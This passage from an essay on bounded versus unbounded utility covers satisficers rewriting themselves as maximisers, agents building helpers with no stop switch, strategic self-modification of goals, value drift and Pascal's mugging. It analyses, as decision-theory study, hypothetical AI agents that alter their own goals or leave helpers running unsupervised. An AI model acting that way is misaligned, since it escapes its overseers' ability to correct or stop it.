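| Expected M/(1 + M) | 0.333 | 0.295 |

The agent takes the certain unit, even though it is sure its true function is either B or L and the gamble is better under both. The extra bound makes the agent more cautious than either function warrants.

The agent could avoid this by leaving B alone and replacing L with L/(1 + L) before combining them, so that the unlikely function never contributes more than a millionth. But then the agent would no longer take seriously the possibility that its utility is unbounded. Even if it later became certain that L was its true function, it would keep one unit rather than trade it for an even chance of a billion.

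## How a bounded agent could still produce an unbounded one

An agent that judges every change by a bounded utility function never adopts an unbounded one just to get the larger utilities it assigns, but it may still acquire one, or build another agent that has one, for other reasons. It might aim for a target level of utility instead of the maximum, stop caring what its successor wants, build a helper with other goals, change itself to influence a rival, or make mistakes. Only some of these favour unbounded utility in particular, and the rest could replace the old function with almost any other.

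### Satisficers that turn into maximisers

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes one whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is 9. It meets that threshold once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser with the capped utility function min(n, 9), where n is the number of paperclips, would go on checking its work at that point, because its expected utility would be only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

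Satisficers therefore look less dangerous than maximisers, but Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. He relies on this inequality, in which E stands for expected value:

E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So if a satisficer has a plan that would reach its threshold, it could also turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the plan. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is easier. Armstrong sets aside cases in which other agents punish the agent for being a maximiser.

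The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable whenever staying a satisficer is, but not that the satisficer prefers to change. If both options reach the threshold, the satisficer accepts either. In the comments, BruceyB gave an example in which only becoming a maximiser reaches the threshold.

Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is nine paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would take the nine, because they meet her threshold, so she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below it. A maximiser would turn down the nine and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Because that meets her threshold, Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

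An agent that maximises the expected value of min(n, 9) has no reason to do the same, because a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to it:

| Policy after winning the toss | Expected n | Expected min(n, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the nine | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Hold out for the ten | 9 | 8.5 |

Even Sally doesn't need to become a maximiser permanently. She only needs to make sure she refuses the nine paperclips. A commenter pointed out that she could do this without rewriting herself, by choosing a whole strategy in advance and sticking to it. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave as a maximiser. In this game it would, because nine is the highest expected number any strategy can achieve. With a threshold of 8.75, however, she could plan to refuse the nine half the time, for an expected 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 8.75. A satisficer that chooses strategies has to maximise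 only when its threshold equals the highest expected value it can achieve.

### Thresholds inside and outside the expectation

Sally and the capped agent both apply a cap of nine, but at different points in the calculation. Sally works out the expected number of paperclips and then stops caring above nine, so she in effect maximises min(E[n], 9). The capped agent caps the value of each outcome at nine and then takes the average, so it maximises E[min(n, 9)].

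Another commenter on Armstrong's post showed how much this matters, using the example of a 10^(−100) chance of 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is 10, so Sally finds the gamble as good as nine paperclips for certain. The capped agent values it at 9 × 10^(−100) and would much rather have nine certain paperclips.

Sally would give up eight certain paperclips for a 10^(−100) chance of 9 × 10^100, since the gamble just reaches her threshold and eight paperclips do not. For any certain number below nine, and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to tempt her. In this range she is as reckless as an agent with unbounded utility. Her threshold only stops her from preferring a long shot to an option that already meets it.

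No utility function represents Sally's preferences in the standard way, because they violate an axiom called independence. The axiom requires an agent that is indifferent between two prizes to be indifferent between gambles that differ only in which of those prizes they offer. Sally is indifferent between nine paperclips and ten. But she prefers an even chance of eight or ten to an even chance of eight or nine, which is why she rewrites herself.

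The two formulas are easy to confuse. One critic of Armstrong proposed putting the satisfaction inside the utility function by setting utility to 9 if the expected number of paperclips is at least 9, and to the expected number otherwise. The critic thought such an agent would be indifferent about becoming a maximiser, and Armstrong replied that it was just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. But the formula as written is min(E[n], 9), and an agent that followed it would rewrite itself on the game show just as Sally does. The critic would be right only if the cap applied to the number of paperclips in each outcome.

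In Armstrong's argument, the agent therefore loses a threshold, not a bound. Sally becomes an agent whose utility is n, which is unbounded, but her threshold already applied to n. A satisficer with the utility function 1 − 2^(−n) and a threshold of 0.9 would become a maximiser of 1 − 2^(−n), which never reaches 1.

### Targets with an upper limit

Some agents with a target could miss it by becoming maximisers. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong (2017) considers agents that maximise f(E(U)), where E(U) is expected utility and f rises in some places and falls in others. For a satisficer, f is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it, so a higher expected utility is never worse. If f is instead 1 when expected utility is between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise, becoming a maximiser could raise the agent's expected utility above 6, where f is 0.

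In Armstrong's example, three actions produce utilities of 0, 5 and 10. One is removed at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. If it always takes the higher, it gets 5, 10 or 10, for an average of about 8.3, and if it always takes the lower, it averages about 1.7. Choosing at random gives an average of 5, which is the target. So does choosing in a circle, with 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. Every fixed policy based on a consistent ranking of the three actions misses the target, so no such policy works if the agent must commit in advance.

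The companion post *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) gives a simpler case. An agent draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives whichever it picks. Picking at random yields 1/2 on average, and always picking the larger yields 2/3. An agent that wants an expected value close to 1/2 will not always pick the larger number, but one that wants close to 2/3 will. So an upper limit on the target prevents maximising only if that limit is below what a maximiser would achieve.

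*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a related design for agents that aim to keep an expected total within an interval. If the top of the interval is the highest total the agent can achieve, the agent starts out as a form of satisficer. As it acts, it shifts and narrows the interval to fit the action it is considering, and it can end up avoiding maximisation where an ordinary satisficer would not. It can therefore develop in the opposite direction to Sally.

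These agents can still be unsafe in other ways. Armstrong notes that an agent could combine an extreme, highly optimised policy with a random, inefficient one and still have an average within the permitted range. Because the range limits only the average, it also allows long shots. A 10^(−100) chance of 5 × 10^100 units has an expected value of 5, in the middle of the range from 4 to 6.

### Indifference above the cap

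An agent that maximises the expected value of a capped function avoids Sally's problem, but it may have no preference about its successor. Suppose an agent with utility min(n, 9) has 20 units of some good, with nine of them in a vault that no successor can open. It could adopt the unbounded function U′(n) = n. Its successor would then trade the 11 loose units for a 1-in-1,000 chance of 20,000, because the expected value of that gamble is 20 units. The original agent is indifferent to the trade, since the nine units in the vault keep its utility at 9 whatever happens.

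The vault is essential because without it, the successor might stake all 20 units on a 1-in-1,000 chance of 40,000. The original function assigns 0.009 to this gamble and 9 to keeping the units. The agent would refuse to adopt U′ if it saw any chance of such an offer and had nothing to gain from the change.

An agent with the asymptotic function 1 − 2^(−n) always objects to the loss of the loose units, but less strongly as the vault fills. The next table assumes that the successor will make the same gamble with 11 loose units. The last column gives the largest risk of losing everything, including the contents of the vault, that the asymptotic agent would accept to prevent the change.

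| Units in the vault | Loss to the capped agent | Loss to the asymptotic agent | Largest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.00195 | about 1 in 500 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.00000095 | about 1 in a million |
| 50 | 0 | 9 × 10^(−16) | about 1 in 10^15 |

With 50 units in the vault, the agent still prefers to keep its utility function, but almost any loss or danger from keeping it is enough to make the agent give it up.

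An exact tie requires a perfect vault, which no real agent has. The capped agent would favour the change if the successor's larger stock made losing the nine units even slightly less likely. It would oppose the change if the successor's schemes put the vault at risk. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post similarly argued that a maximiser would rarely face exactly balanced strategies in the real world. Satisficers face such ties all the time, because every option above the threshold is equally acceptable to them.

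When possible successors tie, the capped agent has no reason to prefer an unbounded one. It would be equally satisfied with a successor that wants staples, or one that wants nothing, as long as the vault stays shut. A tie-breaking rule would determine which it chooses. An agent like Hibbard's, which changes its policy only for a strict improvement, would keep its current utility function.

### Helpers that keep running

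A bounded agent can also build another agent without changing its own preferences. One comment on Armstrong's post argued that this is the real difficulty, rather than satisficers wanting to become maximisers. Building a helper that gathers as many resources as possible is often a simple and effective way to reach a target, and the helper may keep going unsupervised after the target is met unless someone takes care to prevent it.

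A capped maximiser can also produce an unbounded agent. Suppose an agent with utility min(n, 9), where n is the number of paperclips, has a 95% chance of making nine paperclips by itself and will otherwise make none. Working alone has an expected utility of 8.55. It could instead build a helper that makes as many paperclips as it can and hands over the first nine. If this succeeds 99% of the time, building the helper has an expected utility of 8.91, so the agent builds it.

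The agent could add a switch that stops the helper at nine. But if the switch had a 0.1% chance of going off before the helper had made anything, the expected utility would fall to about 8.90. The agent would leave the switch out, because its utility function gives no weight to what the helper does after the ninth paperclip. An asymptotic agent has a slight reason to want the helper to continue, because nine paperclips have a utility of 0.998 and all the additional ones together could add almost 0.002.

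In *Stopping Superintelligence*, Tyler discusses how to build a superintelligent agent that does not object to being switched off. He suggests first putting the agent into a quiescent state, in which its utility depends on no longer doing what used to produce utility. This would give it a reason to make sure that its helpers could stop too. He also suggests that the agent should treat the helpers it builds as parts of its own body, to be switched off along with it, and keep track of outside contractors so that it can tell them to stop. These measures make the agent care about what its helpers do, which min(n, 9) does not. It is difficult to specify this concern precisely, since a helper need not look like a maximiser. Another commenter mentioned a self-replicating machine that makes paperclips, which would be nowhere near a maximiser but still extremely dangerous.

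A bounded agent that delegates its work can end up building a helper with unbounded utility, because "make as many paperclips as you can" is a short instruction that rules out stopping too early. But the builder only needs a helper that won't stop before nine. A helper with a cap of a million would work just as well, as would one with an asymptotic utility function that put enough value on the first nine paperclips. The builder's own utility never exceeds 9, however many the helper makes.

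### Changing preferences to influence others

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can have strategic reasons to change its utility function because other agents sometimes respond to the function itself. Otherwise, the agent could presumably do just as well by keeping its old function and acting as its changed self would. These strategic reasons arise only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can observe its utility function at least in part.

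In one example, an AI wants Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward. Once she has been nice, the AI has no reason to give her the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean instead. If the AI could visibly change its utility function so that it would lose a great deal of utility by breaking the promise, Alice would be nice, and the AI would do better by its original function. In another example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would lose an enormous amount of utility if it received less than $80 will probably get $80, unless it meets another agent of the same type, in which case neither gets anything.

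Neither change requires unbounded utility. In the bargaining case, the agent could assign 1 to a deal that gives it at least $80, 0 to no deal and −1 to any deal that gives it less. It would turn down $79 just as firmly as an agent whose utilities were a million times larger. Similarly, breaking the promise only has to lower the AI's utility by more than the reward raises it.

A bounded agent could adopt an unbounded utility function as part of an alliance. Miller and colleagues imagine one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, they both adopt a function that gives half its weight to each good, and both expect to get more of what they originally wanted. If one ally instead has a bounded function B, with values from 0 to 1, and the other has the unbounded function L(n) = n, their shared function, half of B plus half of L, is unbounded. The bounded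 agent would adopt it because it expects doing so to increase B.

A bounded agent has to allow for the risk that its successor will stake everything on a long shot. Suppose the agent can expect a B of 0.6 alone. In the alliance, it can expect 0.9 if no tempting long shot comes along, but will probably end up with almost nothing if one does. If the chance of a tempting long shot is 30%, the alliance is worth about 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the agent should join. If the chance is 40%, the alliance is worth about 0.54, and the agent should stay out.

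After joining, the agent judges further changes by the shared function, so B might lose its remaining influence. In the story of the two allies, a third, more powerful AI that likes thumbtacks and detests paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their shared function, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximiser has now come to detest paperclips through two voluntary changes. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have made the first change only with a provision against later changes that are worse by its original function. A bounded agent could protect B in the same way, although its partners would trust it less if the provision made its concern for their goals easier to undo.

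Some strategic changes lead away from unbounded utility. Miller and colleagues point out that a paperclip maximiser would be vulnerable to a Pascal's mugger who threatened to eradicate paperclips throughout an infinite universe. It might change its utility function so that it no longer cared about the improbable disasters that such muggers threaten. If potential muggers could see the change, they would have less reason to threaten it.

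Their preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), describes an extreme case of this process. Many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, and they cannot agree to limit the competition. Each day they are paired at random for a game in which they can cooperate reliably only by showing each other that their utility functions favour cooperation. The more weight an AI's function gives to influencing others, the more resources the AI gets. The survivors end up giving almost all the weight to influence, and they may converge on nearly the same function, whichever one best secures resources in such games. That function need not be unbounded. If long shots were common, an AI that staked everything on them would probably not last long.

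The argument for unbounded utility, however, concerned an agent powerful enough to reshape itself and the world as it pleased. According to Miller and colleagues, an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably not change its utility function, because it would have little need to worry about how others treated it. The strategic reasons for changing preferences are therefore weakest for the agents best able to satisfy new ones.

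### Small errors that grow

The reasons so far could apply to a perfectly rational agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent sometimes chooses badly. ("Bounded-rational" here refers to limits on the agent's reasoning, not on its utility.) The paper starts from the model in which Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfect, realistic agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself. In this model, the agent chooses its next policy at each step. As before, no future is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

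Tětek and colleagues allow the agent's choice to fall short of the best by a small amount, ε, measured in expected discounted utility. They then compare what the agent can expect at step t with what its original policy would achieve from the same point. The expected loss can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The proof is short. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The agent's original choice was within ε of the best, so γ^(t−1) × δ cannot be more than ε, and δ cannot be more than ε/γ^(t−1). The other term is there because an agent can't lose more than the whole value of its future. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limits are:

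| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.03 |
| 31 | 0.24 |
| 51 | 1.94 |
| 67 and later | 10, the whole value of the future |

Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. If γ is 0.5, a future is worth at most 2, and the agent could lose all of it by step 9.

Tětek and colleagues show with an example that such losses are possible. An agent can choose between an action with utility 1 and an action with utility 0. At every step it passes control to a slightly different policy, and the policies choose the good action up to a certain step and the bad one from then on. With the numbers in the table, the agent could behave perfectly for 66 steps and earn nothing afterwards. Discounted to the start, the loss is only 0.9^66 × 10, or about 0.0095, which is within the permitted error.

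Other imperfections do not build up in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, its loss never exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 in this example. Slightly wrong beliefs can cause a larger loss, up to about 1.65, but this limit doesn't rise over time either. Such an agent always does what it judges best, so it never makes a change it considers harmful.

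These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and that no human operator corrects it. By the agent's initial standard, it loses no more than ε, so the decline matters only to someone who cares about later steps more than the agent's discounting implies.

An agent with a bounded utility function could adopt an unbounded one by mistake, although the theorem does not predict a drift in that direction. The theorem measures every loss by the original function, which stays between 0 and 1 at each step, and an agent whose policy goes wrong might pursue any goal or none. The earlier agent with 10 units and the utility function 1 − 2^(−n) would lose about 0.998q by adopting U′(n) = n, where q is the chance that someone will offer its successor the disastrous gamble. If it overlooks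 losses of up to 0.01, it could adopt U′ whenever q is below about 1%. If nine or more units were in a vault and only the rest were at stake, it could make this mistake even if the offer were certain, because the loss would be less than 0.002.

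## Bounded utility as an answer to extreme gambles

The argument about changing preferences leaves the decision-theoretic case for bounded utility largely intact, because a bounded agent's utility stays bounded when it considers new preferences, and an agent that values satisfaction without limit had unbounded utility from the start. But an agent with unbounded utility has worse problems than overpaying for the St Petersburg game or giving its wallet to Pascal's mugger.

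### Favourable bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss to anyone who takes them all. Vann McGee constructed one for agents with unbounded utility in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, restate it in dollars for a gambler who values money linearly, however much she has. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers her these bets first:

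| | She loses | She wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1/2 × 3 = $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | $4 if it first comes on toss 1 | $9 if it first comes on toss 2 | 1/4 × 9 − 1/2 × 4 = $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | $10 if it first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it first comes on toss 3 | 1/8 × 21 − 1/4 × 10 = $0.125 |

In all other cases the bet is void. The series is infinite, and each possible loss is twice the previous one plus $2, while each possible win is twice the previous one plus $3. From the second bet on, bet n has an expected gain of 1/2^n dollars, so she accepts them all.

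If tails first comes on toss 2, she wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. If it first comes on toss 3, she wins $21 and loses $22 on bet 4. She always loses a net $1, so the other party can collect it without tossing the coin.

The separate expected gains add up to $2, but the whole package is worth −$1. No finite part of the series has this problem. The first ten bets lose her $1 with probability 511/512 but give her a 1-in-1,024 chance of $3,069, so their expected gain is just under $2. Each further bet cancels the last big win and replaces it with a larger and less likely one, so no big win remains if she takes every bet.

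An agent with bounded utility avoids this trap. Once the coin lands tails, only finitely many bets affect what the agent ends up with. Because its utility is also bounded, the expected utility of taking the first n bets approaches that of taking them all as n grows. So if every bet raises its expected utility, taking them all must be better than taking none. A commenter on *Trust in Bayes* summarised McGee's result similarly, saying that for bounded utilities, the expectation of the sum equals the sum of the expectations.

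In a passage quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, McGee accepted that nobody will ever make infinitely many bets, but thought it would be surprising if rationality worked only for agents with finitely many choices. One reader of that essay compared the bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to add up to plus or minus infinity depending on how we group the terms. We conclude from this that some series have no sum, not that there is a largest integer.

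### Is the loss a failure of rationality?

Arntzenius and colleagues defend unbounded utility with a story in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She cares most about staying and next about eating as much apple as possible. She is better off taking piece 1 whatever she does about the other pieces, and the same is true of every other piece. So she takes them all, and God expels her.

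Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should compare complete patterns of choices. Taking every piece is a bad pattern, and she can easily find a better one, though no pattern is best because she could always add another piece. Similarly, the gambler should reject the package of all McGee's bets and take some large finite number of them.

If Eve decides about one piece at a time, she needs a way to bind herself, such as an irrevocable commitment to stop after a million pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she cannot bind herself and her present choice does not influence her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. They blame her expulsion on her inability to bind herself. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* against excusing a decision rule on that ground.

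The story weakens McGee's argument for bounds, because Eve's utility could easily be bounded. If staying in the Garden is worth 10 and the whole apple is worth 1, her utility never exceeds 11, yet Satan's reasoning is just as tempting. The bounded agent was safe from McGee's bets because its winnings were settled after finitely many of them, whereas Eve's punishment depends on the entire series.

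In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) show how the earlier puzzle about two independent St Petersburg games, A and B, can lead to a loss in only two choices. Lin, who also values money linearly, holds a ticket for A. A stranger across town offers her a ticket for B plus $100 in exchange. The trip costs $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid only $16. Game A is still undecided, so her ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. She keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so she would have been better off staying at home.

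Unlike Eve, Lin can't complain that every strategy was worse than some other, because she had only three: stay, go and trade, or go and keep her ticket. She could still say that each of her choices was reasonable when she made it. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence would also excuse people who break the ordinary rules of expected utility in finite cases, where decision theorists use the same sort of story to show that something is wrong. Lin violates what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, it should be at least as good overall, even if there are infinitely many answers.

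### Savage's axioms

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms include a requirement of this kind. Savage derived both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences among acts. According to his seventh axiom, P7, one act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every outcome the other might produce.

Together with Savage's other axioms, P7 rules out unbounded utility. Let A be a game that pays 2^n units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. Let A+ be the same game, except that it pays 3 units instead of 2 for heads on the first toss. A+ is better, because it pays more in one case and the same in all others. But an agent with unbounded utility prefers A to every prize that A+ could pay. By P7, A is therefore at least as good as A+, which is a contradiction. Peter Fishburn, rather than Savage, proved that the axioms imply boundedness, in 1970, also with gambles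 of the St Petersburg type.

An agent can avoid the conclusion by giving up an axiom. Without P7, the other axioms still produce a utility function for gambles with finitely many outcomes, but it may not match the agent's preferences among gambles with infinitely many. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* instead drops the requirement that the agent can compare every pair of acts. *Utility need not be bounded* objects that arguing for bounds from Savage's axioms is circular if one prefers those axioms because they imply bounds. The objection is fair, but P7 has some appeal of its own, and Lin's wasted trip gives a separate reason to want something like it.

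### When expected utilities stay finite

Savage's axioms also cover acts that nobody could perform. A defender of unbounded utility might therefore ignore the St Petersburg game and require only that expected utility is finite for gambles the agent takes seriously. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives an example in which each planet is worth 1 unit and the universe has exactly n planets with probability 2^(−n). Utility has no ceiling, but its expected value is 2. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms under which every gamble has a finite expected utility even though the utility function need not be bounded.

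However, such an agent depends on its probabilities falling fast enough. Suppose the agent in the planet example gives one chance in a billion to a rival theory, on which the probability of n planets falls in proportion to 1/n². On that theory the expected number of planets is infinite, so by Hájek and Smithson's argument the agent's overall expectation is infinite too. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*'s author replied to the reader that finite expectations require a very strange bias against large things. In a discussion of a forum post by MichaelStJules, a commenter similarly objected that Savage's axioms require preferences even over physically impossible acts. MichaelStJules answered that "physically impossible" usually just means extremely improbable.

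de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, shows how serious the difficulty is for an agent with a very open mind. The agent acts and receives perceptions in turn, forever, and its utility depends on the whole sequence of perceptions. It gives some positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and some program can calculate lower limits for these probabilities. Suppose also that the agent's utility has no upper bound and that a program can find sequences of perceptions with utility above any given number. De Blanc proves that every policy the agent could follow then has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded below in the same way, it is always undefined.

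The proof relies on how fast the outputs of programs can grow. If we list all programs in order, the largest output among the first j programs exceeds the value at j of any function that a program can compute, infinitely often as j increases. The agent's probabilities never fall below a lower bound that a program can compute. De Blanc can therefore find infinitely many environments whose utility is at least one divided by their probability. Each adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum never settles on a finite number.

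De Blanc assumes that an agent's utility depends only on its perceptions. He calls this assumption philosophically questionable because it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families but not about the families themselves. It does fit an agent that wants to maximize a reward signal it receives. The theorem does not apply to an agent with narrower beliefs, but such an agent must be certain that a great many possible environments are not real, a certainty that an agent with bounded utility does not need.

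Finite expectations prevent Lin's particular mistake and keep the agent's policies comparable, but they do not make an unbounded agent any less reckless.

### Reasons for an unbounded agent to change itself

An agent with unbounded utility may therefore have reason to change its own preferences or limit its later choices. MichaelStJules (2022), in *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, compares such an agent to a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue him only if she can tell that he will pay her afterwards, but once he is safe he would rather keep his money. He does better if he can commit to paying. An unbounded agent could similarly commit to keeping the best St Petersburg ticket anyone has offered it, even after it learns what the ticket paid. The problem may then lie in judging each choice separately rather than in unbounded utility.

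Lin could make such a commitment by adopting a bounded utility function. Suppose that before her trip she makes herself indifferent to money above $1,024. Ticket A is then worth about $11 to her, because the first ten possible prizes contribute $1 each and all the others together contribute $1. B pays at least $2, so the swap gives her at least $102, and she will accept it no matter what B has paid. By her present, unbounded preferences, this is an improvement, because B plus $50 is better than A.

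But the new preferences would also make her sell her next undecided St Petersburg ticket for $12, a disaster by her present preferences. She would do better to give herself a strong wish to complete this one swap, or to hand her ticket to a friend with instructions to trade. Either would leave her utility unbounded. Judged by her present preferences, she should choose the commitment that loses her the least, and a general ceiling on her utility would lose her a great deal.

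Commitments can also fail. Arntzenius and colleagues note that if Eve plans to stop but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she is practically certain to take infinitely many. Eve's commitment has to work almost perfectly, whereas Lin only has to keep hers once. MichaelStJules considers precommitments messy, risky and ad hoc, and is unsure whether they solve the problem in general. Bounded utility seems cleaner to him because it provably works in idealised cases.

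In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong asks which preferences an agent with unstable preferences would end up with. An agent that keeps losing resources through a series of trades has a reason to change its preferences to stop the losses, which usually means becoming an expected utility maximiser. The function it ends up maximising may differ from the one it started with, and depends on its memory, its computing power and the situations it expects to face. The pressure to change also depends on how many related decisions the agent makes, from none for a single decision to a great deal for trillions. Armstrong is writing about agents that violate the usual finite axioms, and the post does not imply that they end up with bounded utility.

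Russell and Isaacs say more precisely that a stable agent's preferences must not allow an endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. Ordinary bounded utility functions meet this condition, but so do some preferences with infinite values. Their example is Maggie, who can stay at home, go to the park or go to the aquarium. She finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park, so she cares about her chance of going to the park only when her options give her equal chances of going to the aquarium. No ordinary utility function represents her preferences, because they violate continuity, yet she never makes Lin's mistake.

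So an unbounded agent that reforms itself has to become bounded only if it wants both to satisfy the countable principle and to keep continuity. Maggie's alternative does not help against muggers, because she would give up a certain trip to the park for even the tiniest chance of the aquarium.

### A mugger who offers greater capacity

In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger offers Pascal extra happy days. Suppose he instead offers to rebuild Pascal's mind to allow far more satisfaction. In the earlier model, an agent's satisfaction W is its capacity multiplied by the degree to which its preferences are fulfilled. Pascal's satisfaction is currently 1 and would fall to 0.9 without his wallet. In return for the wallet, the mugger promises him a capacity of 10^18 and complete fulfilment. As in the dialogue, Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger will keep his promise is 10^(−16).

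If Pascal's utility is W, the promise is worth 100 to him and his wallet is worth 0.1, so he pays. If his utility is W/(1 + W), he would still like the new mind, but he pays only if the chance of success is above 1 in 20, no matter how large the capacity is. Other agents from the earlier sections respond as follows.

| What the agent values | Response to the offer |
|---|---|
| Years, up to the number it can enjoy: min(n, k) | Pays if n and k are large enough |
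| Up to nine years, whatever its capacity: min(n, 9) | Refuses, because greater capacity is worth nothing to it |
| Its desires, under totalism or differentialism | Pays |
| Its desires, under proportionalism or anti-frustrationism | Refuses at low odds, because it can gain only a little |
| The unlimited satisfaction of a later self, with a weight of one in a million | Pays, but for an offer about a million times larger |
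| Expected satisfaction up to a threshold, like Sally the satisficer | Pays if it would otherwise fall short of the threshold |

Every agent in the table that pays the mugger already had a utility function with no upper bound before they met. An agent with attachments like Arneson's may also refuse to pay.

This offer may be easier to believe than the original one, because the mugger only has to alter one mind, as Zinke's preference adjustment machine does, rather than create 10^18 happy days. Pascal might reasonably doubt that "10^18 times as much satisfaction" has a definite meaning. But if his utility is W, he would need to be almost certain that it doesn't in order to refuse, because the mugger can always raise the number.

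### What a bound still costs

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of choice under uncertainty is reckless, timid or intransitive. Suppose you have a ticket that guarantees one happy year, and someone offers you a series of swaps. Each swap multiplies the number of years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999. It seems foolish to refuse ten times the prize because of a one-in-a-thousand reduction in your chances. But after 50,000 swaps, your chance of getting 10^50,000 years would be about 2 × 10^(−22), and you would almost certainly get nothing.

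A reckless agent makes every swap. An intransitive agent prefers each new ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first ticket to the last. An agent with bounded utility is timid and eventually refuses a swap. With the utility function 1 − 2^(−n), it makes the first swap, which raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.998024. It refuses the second, because a ticket with a 0.998001 probability of winning cannot have an expected utility above 0.998001, whatever the prize. A function that approaches its bound more slowly would only delay the refusal. Refusing is hard to defend for someone who thinks ten times as many happy years is always much better, though the other two options seem at least as bad.

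A bounded agent's willingness to gamble can depend on things it cannot affect. Suppose utility is n/(1 + n), where n is the total number of happy lives, past and future, in billions. The agent can add one billion lives for certain or take a 40% chance of adding ten billion. If there have been no other happy lives, the certain option is better, with an expected utility of 0.5 against 0.364. If there have already been 100 billion, the gamble is better, at 0.99046 against 0.99020. The agent would therefore need to study ancient history before choosing. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* calls this the Egyptology objection and attributes it to Wilkinson, but thinks it matters less when we add value gradually and can see the returns diminish.

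Some bounded functions avoid the problem. If the utility of n units of value is 1 − 2^(−n), any value that already exists shrinks all differences in utility by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. But the agent is then so cautious in every world that it never prefers a 50% chance of any gain, however large, to a certain gain of one unit. Stretching the function horizontally changes only the size of that unit.

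Another problem with bounded theories is that they sometimes recommend prospects that are better for no one and worse for some people, if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare. Kosonen (2022) shows this in *Tiny probabilities of vast value*. For example, suppose ten people can each have 1 unit of welfare for certain, or take a joint gamble with a 70% chance of 5 units each and a 30% chance of nothing. We apply the function x/(1 + x) first to one person's welfare and then to the total.

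| | 1 unit each for certain | 70% chance of 5 units each |
|---|---|---|
| For each person | 0.5 | 0.583 |
| For the total | 0.909 | 0.686 |

Even judged by a bounded utility function, the gamble is better for each of the ten people. But an agent that applies the bound to their total chooses the certain option, because the total is already near the ceiling even though no individual is. If the agent instead applied the function to each person separately and added the results, it would agree with the ten people, but its utility would increase without limit as the population grew. An agent that cares only about its own satisfaction doesn't face this conflict.

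Some critics argue that bounds achieve little because very large finite stakes cause similar problems to infinite ones. An agent that values money linearly up to $10 trillion would accept the first 40 of McGee's bets as a package. It would almost always lose a dollar, in return for about a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning $3.3 trillion. If it played once a second, it would win about once every 35,000 years on average.

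This agent is not making Lin's mistake, since it has a real chance of winning and a positive expected gain. But anyone who wanted a bound to avoid betting on remote chances would be disappointed. A ceiling of $10,000 would make the agent refuse the package, but also make it indifferent to any gain beyond $10,000.

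## Bounded goals as a safety design for AI

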